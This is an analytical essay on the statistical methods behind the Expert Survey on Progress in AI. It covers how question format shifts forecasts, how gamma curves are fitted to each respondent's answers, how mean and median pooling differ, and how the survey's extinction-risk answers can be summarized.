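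The dates listed in the questions might still act as hints and explain why the two surveys differ. Researchers asked for the year by which each event would have a 10% chance of happening gave similar answers for HLMI and subjective experience, about five or six years away. But when asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 10% for HLMI and 25% for subjective experience. Ten years was the earliest date listed in ESPAI but the middle date in the subjective experience survey, and people may tend to give middling probabilities for the middle date. This evidence is only suggestive because the two events are so different.

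The explanation that best fits ESPAI's direction is that people start low in both formats. Someone counting years starts from today, and someone giving a probability starts from 0%, because no such machine exists yet. If both stop too soon, they give too few years or too small a probability, so forecasts come out early in the year format and late in the probability format. Experiments by Epley and Gilovich in the 2000s support the general idea. For example, people estimating when George Washington became president often start from 1776 and don't go far enough. The subjective-experience survey doesn't fit this explanation well, because respondents started with a median of 1% for 2024 and still gave a higher probability for 2034 than the other format implied.

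Many respondents may also have no single curve in mind. A researcher might find any probability from 25% to 55% reasonable for HLMI within 20 years. A cautious researcher may give the low end of that range when asked how likely HLMI is, but name the first year for which 50% seems defensible when asked how many years until a 50% chance. This would also produce ESPAI's pattern, but nobody has tested it there.

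ESPAI could easily test the low-start explanation by asking some respondents for the 90% date first, or for the probability for the most distant year first. If low starting points are responsible, people naming years should then give later dates, the answers of people giving probabilities should imply earlier dates, and much of the 17-year gap should disappear.

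## Fitting a curve to each person's three answers

ESPAI asks some respondents for years and others for probabilities. To combine both kinds of answer into one forecast, AI Impacts fits a gamma curve, a standard shape for waiting times, to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Respondents entered only numbers and never saw the resulting curves.

### Why three answers aren't enough

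A survey doesn't need fitted curves if everyone answers in the same format. Müller and Bostrom asked every respondent to name a year for each probability, so *Future progress in artificial intelligence* could report the median answers directly, which were a 50% chance of machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Besides combining ESPAI's two formats, a curve can be used to estimate probabilities between a person's answers. Ana gave the robot cook a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Ana's probability for 2035 must lie between those two, but getting a specific number requires a curve.

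Comparing rounds raises a similar problem, because fixed-years questions count from the date of the survey. Respondents in 2022 gave probabilities of HLMI for 2032, 2042 and 2062, and respondents in 2023 gave them for 2033, 2043 and 2063, so the two rounds have no calendar year in common. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives results from a later round, in 2024.

Grace and colleagues could compare the years that some respondents typed in 2022 and 2023 without fitting any curves. For HLMI, the typed dates and the pooled forecast both moved about 12 to 13 years earlier. For FAOL, the typed dates moved about 38 years earlier and the pooled forecast moved 48. This suggests the curves matter more for FAOL, although the 38-year figure is very uncertain.

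### The gamma curve and the least-squares rule

If *t* is the number of years after the survey, the gamma curve gives the probability that the event has happened by then as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

Analysts can adjust two numbers, the shape *k* and the scale *θ*. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. When *k* is a whole number, the formula describes the wait for *k* breakthroughs that arrive at random, on average *θ* years apart. A higher *k* makes the curve stay low for longer and then climb more steeply, relative to the length of the wait. A higher *θ* stretches the curve to the right.

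To choose *k* and *θ*, the ESPAI analysts use least squares. If a person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, they look for the curve that makes

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

as small as possible. In both formats, the rule measures the miss in probability and not in years.

The median answers from people who named years make a convenient example. Each median comes from a separate question, so the three together may not match any one person's answers.

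| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, median answers | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Gamma curve, shape 1.5, scale 17 | 5 | 20 | 53 |
| FAOL, median answers | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years |
| Gamma curve through the first two answers | 40 | 70 | 112 |
| Gamma curve chosen by least squares | 43 | 69 | 104 |

The HLMI answers suit a gamma curve well. The one in the table gives 88% at 50 years, where the median answer implied 90%.

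A gamma curve can't fit the FAOL answers exactly, because they are evenly spaced, with 10% at 40 years, 50% at 70 and 90% at 100. A gamma curve always takes longer to rise from 50% to 90% than from 10% to 50%. The one that matches the first two answers has a shape of about 6.5 and a scale of about 11.3, and doesn't reach 90% until year 112. Least squares spreads the error across all three points, so the fitted curve gives about 8%, 52% and 88% at 40, 70 and 100 years.

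### When the curve overrules the answer

In the reanalysis that AI Impacts published in December 2024, Adamczewski objects that a curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two answers but generally not three. The fit then distorts a forecast at the points where the respondent's view is known. That might be acceptable if there were a good reason to expect a gamma shape, but the earlier analyses gave none. One possible reason is the idea that breakthroughs arrive at random, but the questionnaire didn't ask people to think that way.

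The least-squares rule can make a bad match worse. When a gamma curve couldn't match all three answers, it often matched two closely and missed the third by a wide margin. In the examples Adamczewski plotted, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.98%. That is odds of about 7,000 to 1, compared with the respondent's 9 to 1.

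Squared error barely penalizes the gap between 90% and 99.98%, because it treats a difference of ten percentage points the same everywhere on the scale. But moving from 90% to 99.98% removes nearly all of a person's doubt, which is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 60%. The typical fit was acceptable, but Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

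The same weakness can leave the answer "never" with almost no effect on the fitted curve. Suppose someone gives FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years and a 50% chance within 100, and writes "never" for 90%, which the analysts enter as 100 million years. A gamma curve through the first two answers reaches 90% after about 176 years and is practically at 100% long before year 100 million. Its squared error is only 0.1² = 0.01, less than that of any curve that reaches 90% only around year 100 million, so it becomes the fitted curve. This may be part of why Grace and colleagues found that the exact number standing in for "never" made no difference. The problem affects few people, since at most about 1% of those who named years for FAOL can have written "never" for the 90% date.

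Adamczewski recommends a different rule called log loss, which minimizes

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))].

Log loss heavily penalizes a curve for being nearly certain where the respondent was not. For the person with the 777-fold error, the penalty is more than 25 times as large as for a ten-point miss on an answer of 50%. In the same plotted examples, the curves fitted with log loss no longer ignored the 10% or 90% answer.

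But using log loss only gives a better gamma curve, and even the best one can't pass through 40, 70 and 100 years. The generalized gamma curve has three adjustable numbers, one more than the gamma curve, but extensive trials suggested that it still can't match every possible set of three answers. Adamczewski therefore prefers interpolating curves, which pass exactly through all the answers and join them smoothly. The interpolating method is proprietary, which makes it harder to examine than a textbook formula, although the fitted curves are public.

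### Bad fits, similar forecasts

Adamczewski tried fitting with log loss, with interpolating curves and with other standard families, but none of these changed the pooled forecast much. Adamczewski suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, but does not fully understand why the effect is so small, since some of the errors were consistently in one direction.

Part of the answer may be that averaging uses only the probability each curve gives for a given year. If a curve gives 99.98% where the respondent said 90%, the error is very large in odds but only about 10 percentage points in probability. The average includes several hundred people, so it would take many such errors in the same direction to change it noticeably.

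The choice of curve matters a good deal for studying individual forecasts, but much less for quoting the headline forecast of 2047. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the changes as improvements, and there is a strong case for matching people's answers even if the headline doesn't change. The code, *espai*, published under the name tadamcz, lets anyone switch between curve families and fitting rules and compare the results.

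### Beyond the last year in the question

All of these tests measure how well a curve matches the answers people gave. FAOL has a larger problem that a closer match can't solve. The fixed-years questions stopped at 50 years, where the median answer was 10%, so at least half of the respondents to these questions never gave a probability above 10%. Their 50% dates fall beyond the 50-year limit, and how far beyond depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

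Here are three common curves that all pass through 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years. Both percentages are median answers, not one person's.

| Curve | Chance at 93 years | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 28% | 142 |
| Gamma | 26% | 159 |
| Lognormal | 22% | 229 |

The answers alone aren't enough to choose between these curves. An interpolating curve has the same problem, because passing through the last answer doesn't determine what happens afterwards. The 50% dates differ by 87 years, but at 93 years, where the pooled forecast for FAOL reaches 50%, the three probabilities are only six points apart. This helps explain how individual dates can be so uncertain while the pooled date barely changes between curve families.

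At least 15% of the people asked for probabilities gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, and so 0% at all three dates. A gamma curve that rises sharply in year 70 fits these answers almost perfectly, and so does one that stays near zero for ten thousand years. Their least-squares errors are nearly the same, so the result depends on where the fitting program stops. Since about half the sample was asked for probabilities, these respondents could add anywhere from zero to about seven percentage points to the pooled probability at year 93.

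### How much of 2116 comes from the curve

The answers support the HLMI date much better. It falls 24 years after the survey, between the 20-year and 40-year points for which some people gave probabilities. The median answers from people who named years also lie on both sides of it, at 20 and 50 years. For most respondents, the curve only fills in a short stretch between two typed answers.

The FAOL date is 93 years after the survey. Among people who named years, the median date was 70 years away for a 50% chance and 100 years away for a 90% chance, so the FAOL date falls between the two. But the people who gave probabilities gave none for dates beyond year 50, so about half of the average at year 93 comes from curves extended past their last answers.

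The typed answers alone allow a very wide range of dates for the pooled curve to reach 50%. People asked for probabilities gave an average of about 25% for 50 years out. If all of their curves jumped to 100% just afterwards, the pooled curve would cross 50% in about 2073. If none of their curves ever rose again, the people who named years would have to average about 75% to bring the pooled curve up to 50%. Their typed answers guarantee that average only by about 500 years out, when at least 85% of them had put the chance at 90% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but the choice of 2116 between them depends largely on an assumption about how the probabilities rise after the first 50 years.

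Small errors can matter because the pooled FAOL curve becomes very flat. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (slightly earlier than the published date) and 80% only in 2843. Suppose switching from gamma to lognormal curves lowered everyone's forecast in the probability format by four percentage points, as it does in the example. The pooled curve would fall by two points and, at its average pace between 50% and 80%, reach 50% almost fifty years later. The delay would probably be shorter, because the curve is steeper near 50%. An error of the same size in the other direction would make the date only about four years earlier, at the average pace between 20% and 50%.

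Adamczewski's tests are reassuring about the choice among ordinary curves but less informative about this problem, because every curve tested must eventually climb to 100%. Someone who gives FAOL a 10% chance in 50 years may think it will probably come later, or that it may well never come. Answers to the fixed-years question don't distinguish these views, and fitting one of these curves always means assuming the first.

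Readers can easily mistake the extended part of a curve for something people said. Adamczewski suggests telling readers that the middle half of forecasts for automation by 2103 runs from 25% to 100%, while warning that no expert directly answered a question about that year. A quarter of the curves stand at 100% by 2103, but less than 8% of all respondents entered 100% for the most distant year they saw. People who named years had no way to enter it, and at most about 15% of those who gave probabilities did so. Most of this certainty therefore came from the curve fitting. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, instead concluded that the people at 100% were "just overconfident", which may be true of some of them.

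A future round could remove much of the guesswork by adding 100 and 200 years to the fixed-years question for FAOL and asking separately how likely it is that FAOL never happens. Showing respondents their fitted curve and letting them correct it would also help, especially for those who entered three zeros.

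## Combining thousands of curves into one: mean, median and other rules

ESPAI's analysts fit about 1,700 curves for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL. To get a single headline date for each, they need a pooling rule, which combines many curves into one. Until 2024, every analysis of the survey used the mean curve. Statisticians have several other rules and don't agree on which is best.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

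Picture everyone's curves on one chart. An analyst can pick a year, draw a vertical line there and average the heights at which the curves cross it. Or the analyst can pick a probability, draw a horizontal line and average the years. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call these vertical and horizontal averaging. If the curves are F₁, …, Fₙ, the vertical average is

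F_V(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

For the horizontal average, let tᵢ(p) be the year in which person *i*'s curve reaches probability *p*. The pooled curve then reaches *p* in the year

t_H(p) = [t₁(p) + … + tₙ(p)] / n.

ESPAI's mean curve is the vertical average.

Suppose one researcher expects the robot cook in about 10 years and another expects it in about 50, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The vertical average rises to 50% around year 10, stays there for decades, and rises again around year 50. The horizontal average has one steep rise around year 30, a date both researchers consider almost impossible.

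Both pooled curves have an average date of 30 years, but their spreads differ. The variance of the vertical average is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual average dates. Here that is 25 + 400 = 425, a standard deviation of about 21 years. The horizontal average keeps the individual curves' standard deviation of 5 years. Vertical averaging therefore counts disagreement between people as uncertainty in the forecast, while horizontal averaging leaves it out.

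Some statisticians complain that vertical averaging, which averages the probabilities at each date, gives forecasts that are too wide. Others complain that horizontal averaging, which averages the dates at each probability, gives forecasts that are too narrow. Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a slanted line in between and using past results to choose the angle, which is little help for a survey whose main forecasts have not come due. Even frequent results don't settle which method to use. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' weekly forecasts of American deaths, began with a horizontal average, switched to the median in July 2020 and switched to a weighted horizontal average in November 2021.

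### Three rules for a single year

For any one year, let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities that *n* people give.

- The mean is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.
- The median is the middle probability after sorting, or the point halfway between the two middle ones if *n* is even.
- The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The pooled odds are O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O/(1 + O).

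Suppose three people give 2%, 10% and 90%, and the first of them then drops to 0.1%.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 9% |

The pooled odds in the last column are the cube root of the first person's odds, because the other two people's odds, 1/9 (for 10%) and 9 (for 90%), multiply to 1. The cube root of 1/49 is about 0.27, or a probability of 21%. The cube root of 1/999 is about 0.10, or 9%.

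The first person has gone from 1 chance in 50 to 1 in 1,000. If that person has seen the robot fail its tests, the change is important information, and the mean barely reflects it. But if the person just typed a small number to mean "no", the geometric mean of odds gives a careless answer a lot of influence. Adamczewski finds this rule appealing in theory, but only where extreme answers should be taken at face value.

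The geometric mean of odds is appealing in theory partly because of how it handles new evidence. Suppose two people give 10% and 90%, and then news arrives that multiplies the odds by 9 for both of them. They now give 50% and about 99%, so their mean rises from 50% to 74%. But someone who started from the pooled 50% and applied the same news would arrive at 90%. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling before or after the news gives the same 90%. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, only geometric averaging has this property.

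The mean also has a theoretical justification. If one of two experts is right and nobody knows which, the laws of probability require a plain average. With answers of 1% and 10%, that is ½ × 1% + ½ × 10% = 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. A forum post called *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean when a reader trusts experts in general but can't tell which of them to trust. ESPAI's readers are in roughly this position. The respondents also work mostly from the same public evidence, so an answer of 0.1% probably reflects a different way of thinking about the question rather more than inside knowledge. I think this favors the mean, but only slightly.

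### Zeros, ones and "never"

The geometric mean of odds fails on the ESPAI data because some of the probabilities are 0% or 100%. The method multiplies everyone's odds together, and a probability of 0% means odds of zero, so one such answer in a thousand makes the pooled probability 0%. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%. If both occur, the result is undefined. Adamczewski found that for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Computer rounding adds a bias, because standard software can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. More careful arithmetic would fix the rounding, but it wouldn't remove the 0% and 100% answers that many respondents typed themselves.

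One option is to replace the most extreme answers with milder ones, which statisticians call winsorizing. For example, if three people answer 0%, 10% and 90%, the analyst might raise any answer below a chosen floor to that floor and lower any answer above a matching ceiling to that ceiling.

| Floor | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 32% |

Adamczewski rejects this method for a headline forecast because the result depends on the floor the analyst chooses. But the method does help show how the mean treats extreme answers. The plain mean of these three answers is 33%, almost the same as the result in the last row. In the real data, for both HLMI and FAOL, the mean curve also roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 1 in 10. By that comparison, using the mean is like treating any answer below 10% as 10% and any answer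 above 90% as 90%, which is strange when the survey asks half its respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

Averaging years fails because dates have no upper limit. These are the raw answers from people who named years in 2023.

| Years until | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 5 | 41 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 20 | 1,310 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 50 | 457,000 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 40 | 508,000 |
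| 50% chance of FAOL | 70 | 784,000 |
| 90% chance of FAOL | 100 | 1,010,000 |

The average forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) can fall in the year 786,000 without anyone having predicted that date. About 387 people named years for FAOL, and the analysts entered "never" as 100 million years, so three such entries are enough to produce an average of about 775,000 years. If the analysts had entered a billion years instead, the average would have been about ten times longer. The average for a 50% chance of HLMI is too low to include even one "never", but a few distant dates still raise it from 20 years to 1,310.

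The vertical average limits how much one respondent can change the result. Someone who answers "never" contributes a probability of zero, which can lower the pooled probability by at most 1/n, where n is the number of respondents.

Müller and Bostrom faced a milder form of the problem in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, where the latest date participants could choose was the year 5000. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040 and their mean was 2081. They explain that outliers can lie far in the future but not in the past, so the mean is always later than the median. If one of the roughly 170 participants had changed an answer from 2040 to 5000, the mean would have moved about 17 years later.

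### Why the median works in both directions

An analyst who uses medians doesn't have to choose between vertical and horizontal pooling, because both give the same curve. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, a 2013 paper by Hora and colleagues, had already proved it under certain conditions. Taylor and Meng extend the result to pooling along slanted lines when the number of curves is odd.

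The proof is short. Take 2m + 1 curves that rise steadily, and pick any year *t* and any probability *p*. A person's curve is at or above *p* in year *t* exactly when that person's date for *p* is year *t* or earlier:

Fᵢ(t) ≥ p if and only if tᵢ(p) ≤ t.

The median probability in year *t* is at least *p* when at least m + 1 curves have reached *p* by then. Those curves belong to the people whose dates for *p* are year *t* or earlier, so the median date for *p* is also year *t* or earlier. The same reasoning works in reverse. Since this holds for every year and every probability, taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates.

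The median gives the same curve whether it is taken across years or across probabilities, because it only requires counting people on each side of a line. A mean also depends on how far they are from the line, and a distance in years is not a distance in percentage points. With an even number of curves, the two results can differ, because the median is then the average of the two middle values. For two people, the median is the mean, and the results differ as much as they did for the robot cook. For several hundred people, the two middle values are usually so close that the difference hardly matters.

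"Never" causes no trouble here either, since it counts as one more late date, however late the analysts make it.

### Above at first, below later

The mean and median curves differ systematically. The first half of the pattern already appears in the raw answers from people who gave probabilities.

| Chance within | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
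| 20 years | 35% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 55% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The mean is higher in every row. Adamczewski plotted the pooled mean and median curves for HLMI, FAOL and four single occupations. In all six cases, the mean curve started above the median curve and ended below it.

For example, suppose five people are each almost certain when an AI milestone will be reached, and their dates are 20, 60, 80, 150 and 600 years away. The mean curve rises by 20 percentage points at each date, so the earliest forecast lifts it to 20% after 20 years, and the latest keeps it at 80% from year 150 until year 600, when it reaches 100%. The median curve stays near zero for 80 years and then jumps to nearly 100%, because it changes only when the third person's date arrives.

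For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, Adamczewski found that a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pulls the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100 there are two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. By 2200 the median is higher than the mean, and by 2500 most of the curves are close to 100%, with a sizable minority still far below. Many of these distant probabilities come from curve fitting, so respondents' actual beliefs may be less sharply clustered than the chart suggests. The HLMI forecasts change over time in the same way, but they are less skewed and never split into two clusters.

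A split like this makes the median unstable. If 48 of 100 people answer 2%, four answer 50% and 48 answer 98%, the mean and the median are both 50%. If five people then switch from 2% to 98%, the mean rises to about 55%, while the median rises to 98%.

The median can also make a divided group look confident. In the example with five people, the median curve leaves almost no doubt about year 80, although the five dates are centuries apart. Hora and colleagues find that the median is better calibrated than the mean, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often things happen. But their result assumes that the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Neither assumption looks safe for AI researchers, who read the same papers and whose answers shift by decades with the wording of a question.

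### What happens in 2047

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a median, but that is the year in which the mean curve for HLMI crosses 50%. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) also call the 45-year wait from the 2016 round a median, although it too came from averaged curves.

The mistake happens to make little difference to the 50% date. By the proof above, the median curve crosses 50% at the median of the respondents' own 50% dates, and Adamczewski reports that the two methods give very similar years there. The mean curve starts above the median curve and ends below it, so the two must cross, and in this survey they cross near 50%.

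The mistake matters much more elsewhere on the curve. The pooled forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Among people who named years, the median date for a 10% chance was 2063. Among people who gave probabilities, the median did not reach 10% until 2073. Saying that the median researcher sees a 10% chance of full automation by 2037 would therefore be wrong by about 25 to 35 years.

Even with a true median curve, "the median expert" is a loose phrase, because the person in the middle can change from one forecast year to the next. Possibly no respondent holds the view that the whole curve describes. For 2047, it is more accurate to say that the average of the probabilities from 1,714 researchers reaches 50% in that year.

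### A survey with three summaries side by side

Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided much of this confusion in their results. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They asked when each of five scenarios would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In these scenarios, AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. Many separate systems do the tasks between them in the "narrow" scenarios, and a single system does them all in the "broad" ones. Here are their results for a 50% chance, in years from the survey.

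| | 50% narrow | 90% narrow | 90% broad | 99% narrow | 99% broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 10 | 25 | 32.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean answer | 22 | 65 | 61 | 78 | 106 |
| Median of fitted curves | 12 | 25 | 33 | 50 | 56 |

The middle row is an average of years, so it is not comparable to ESPAI's mean curve. The team did not compute a mean curve of that kind. The averages are about 1.5 to more than 2.5 times the median answers. The abstract uses the medians and gives 50 years for the 99% scenarios. If it had used the means, it would have given 78 and 106 years.

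Comparing the first and last rows also helps show how much the curve fitting changes the results. If every fitted curve passed exactly through the respondent's answers, the median curve would pass through the median answers and the rows would match, so most of the difference should come from the gamma curves. Across all fifteen dates the team printed, the largest difference is about six and a half years and the others are under three.

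All three summaries are biased toward earlier dates, however, because the team treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out. Fifteen people gave such answers for both of the 99% scenarios. A median can include "never" answers. If the team had kept these people, the median would have moved to roughly the 55th percentile of the answers it did use.

### A narrow band around a wide disagreement

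ESPAI's charts show a 95% confidence interval around the mean curve, computed by bootstrapping. The analysts draw a random sample from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculate the mean curve. They do this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

A 95% confidence band around the mean extends roughly 1.96 × s/√n on either side, where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities and *n* is the number of respondents. If *s* is 35 percentage points, the band is about ±3.2 points for the 461 people who answered about HLMI in 2022 and ±1.7 points for the 1,714 who answered in 2023. By contrast, the middle 70% of the raw 2023 answers about HLMI within 40 years ran from 10% to 95%.

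Near 2047, an error of 1.7 points corresponds to one to four years on the HLMI curve. Asking for a year instead of a probability changed the forecast by 17 years, but the band doesn't include this difference because it covers only random variation in who answered.

Adamczewski's shaded band shows only the middle half of the individual curves, because a band with 95% of them would have covered almost the whole chart. In the combined forecast for tasks and jobs, a quarter of the curves are below 1% in 2048, the year after the headline date, and another quarter are above 60%. The band shows expert opinion far better than the confidence interval does, but part of its width comes from people having answered different versions of the question.

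### One date for tasks and jobs

For the combined forecast, Adamczewski puts the HLMI and FAOL curves into one set before aggregating them. Without an adjustment, the HLMI answers would have had 69% of the weight, only because AI Impacts gave that question to more people. To give the two questions equal weight, Adamczewski resamples the FAOL answers so that each counts a little more than twice on average.

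| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| Both, interpolating curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

The last row merges two groups who disagree by six decades, yet its forecast is narrower than either group's and reaches 80% earlier than both. Merging can't be the cause, because the mean of the merged answers would lie halfway between the two groups' mean curves. In 2110 those curves stand at 80% and 50%, so the merged curve would be at 65% and would reach 80% some time later. A rough interpolation between the published points puts its 20% date near 2036 and its 50% date in the 2070s.

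So the merger accounts for the 50% date of 2073, and the median rule accounts for most of the narrowing. Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year and suggests, as the shortest acceptable summary, that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Giving a range is sound advice, but this range depends heavily on the median rule, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean. The median was attractive mainly because it conveniently gives the same curve in both directions.

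The case for merging rests partly on the near-identical definitions and partly on how people use surveys. Adamczewski expects people to repeat one number whatever the analysts do, and thinks that giving two dates lets readers pick the one they already believe. Grace and colleagues put both dates in their abstract, but most of the papers in Adamczewski's small check that cited either date gave only the HLMI one. A merged date also limits the possible error for someone who doesn't know which wording to trust.

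However, no respondent forecast the merged event. If people pictured one thing when they read "task" and another when they read "occupation", 2073 is not a forecast for either. The analyst also chose to weight the wordings equally, and adding a third wording with a third of the weight could shift the headline date by decades. The gap between the wordings is among the survey's most useful findings, because it shows readers how little they can rely on these dates. A merged date hides that gap, and the shaded band makes it look like ordinary disagreement between experts.

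Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence in the merger, which seems about right. Reporting 2047 and 2116 alongside 2073 would keep most of the merger's benefit and lose less information.

### How far each choice moves the date

Leaving aside the average of years, which no one proposes for ESPAI, the choices rank as follows by their effect on the 50% date.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% date in 2023 |
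|---|---|
| Asking about tasks or about jobs | 69 years |
| Merging the two questions | 26 years later than HLMI alone, 37 years earlier than FAOL alone |
| Asking for a year or for a probability | 17 years for HLMI |
| Pooling by the mean or by the median | Small |
| Fitting gamma curves or other common curves | Very small |

The order of the mean and median dates changes away from the middle of the curve. Under the mean, FAOL reaches 80% in 2843. Under the median, it must reach 80% before 2500, more than three centuries earlier, because most of the individual curves are near certainty by then. The choice of rule also matters at the early end, which is most relevant to someone preparing for fast progress, because the median curve hides the minority who expect FAOL soon.

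## Extinction risk: median, mean, share above 10%, and percentages or odds

Summarizing ESPAI's answers about catastrophe requires no curve fitting or pooling, but the headline can still vary widely with which of four questions and which summary statistic a writer picks.

### The four questions

All respondents get the first question. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, they divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. "Human extinction" is the example given of an extremely bad outcome.

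Near the end of the survey, each person also gets one of three direct questions, chosen at random. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first gives the cause as "future AI advances", and the second as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeats the wording of the first and adds a deadline, "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues report these results:

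| Question | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 661 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 655 | not asked | 5% | 41% |

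Among the 2023 respondents, 95% answered one of the three direct questions. The small numbers in some rows have led some readers to think, wrongly, that most respondents skipped the subject.

None of the four questions asks about extinction alone. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace lists this among the survey's weaknesses, because nobody can tell how much of a 5% answer is for literal extinction. Some respondents commented on other disasters, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those.

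The similar medians are also weaker evidence than they look. Grace and colleagues take them to suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined were extinction or something close to it, but the same people answered both kinds of question in one sitting, and someone who had already entered 5% may simply have entered it again.

### Four true sentences about the same answers

Suppose ten researchers answer the first question with 0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 40%. The median is 5% and the mean is 9%. Six of the ten give at least 5%, and four give at least 10%. The real results from 2023 were similar, with a median of 5%, a mean of 9%, 58% of respondents at 5% or more, and 38% at 10% or more.

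All of the following are true of the real answers:

- The median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.
- Researchers gave it a 9% chance on average.
- More than a third of researchers gave it at least a 10% chance.
- About six in ten researchers gave it less than a 10% chance.

As with forecast dates, the mean is higher than the median because the answers have a long upper tail. In the example, the single answer of 40% accounts for 40 of the 90 points in the total.

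The published shares show roughly how much the tail adds to the mean in the real data. The 62% of respondents who gave less than 10% contributed between one and about four of the mean's nine percentage points. The other 38% therefore contributed between five and eight points, so their own average was between 13% and 21%.

"The median researcher" also doesn't describe a real person, because no respondent could have given the median answer for all five outcomes. Among academics in 2023, the medians from best outcome to worst were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These add up to 75%, but each respondent's five answers had to add up to 100%. The means do add up to 100%, because every respondent's answers did.

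The right statistic depends on its use. Someone weighing the harm of a catastrophe against the effort of preventing it needs one probability, and the mean is a reasonable choice if nobody can tell which experts to trust. Someone who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks should use the median. The share above a threshold shows how common serious worry is, but it depends on the analyst's choice of threshold.

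### Why the median jumps from 5% to 10%

People tend to answer with round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. As opinion shifts, the median therefore stays at 5% for a long time and then jumps to 10%.

A difference of only four percentage points in the share of respondents answering 10% or more can make the risk appear to double. On the direct question about AI advances as the cause, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and the median was 5%. On the direct question about a failure to control AI, 51% gave 10% or more, and the median was 10%.

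The direction of the difference is odd, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Chance may explain the result, since a gap of four points or more would occur by luck about one time in ten with groups of this size. But the medians differed in the same way in 2022. Naming a mechanism may make the disaster easier to imagine, much as listing the hard jobs may have pushed back the forecasts for full automation. The 100-year deadline also narrows the event, but there the answers moved in the logical direction, with the share at 10% or more falling from 47% to 41%.

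Clustering can also make a median very stable. Grace considers a pessimistic case in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the direct questions and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped them. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5% when the three direct questions are combined.

### At least 10%, or more than 10%?

Grace and colleagues write in the abstract that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the section on the direct questions, they write that between 41% and 51% gave a chance "greater than" 10%. The difference in wording matters because so many people answer with round numbers. In the invented group of ten, four people give at least 10%, but only two give more.

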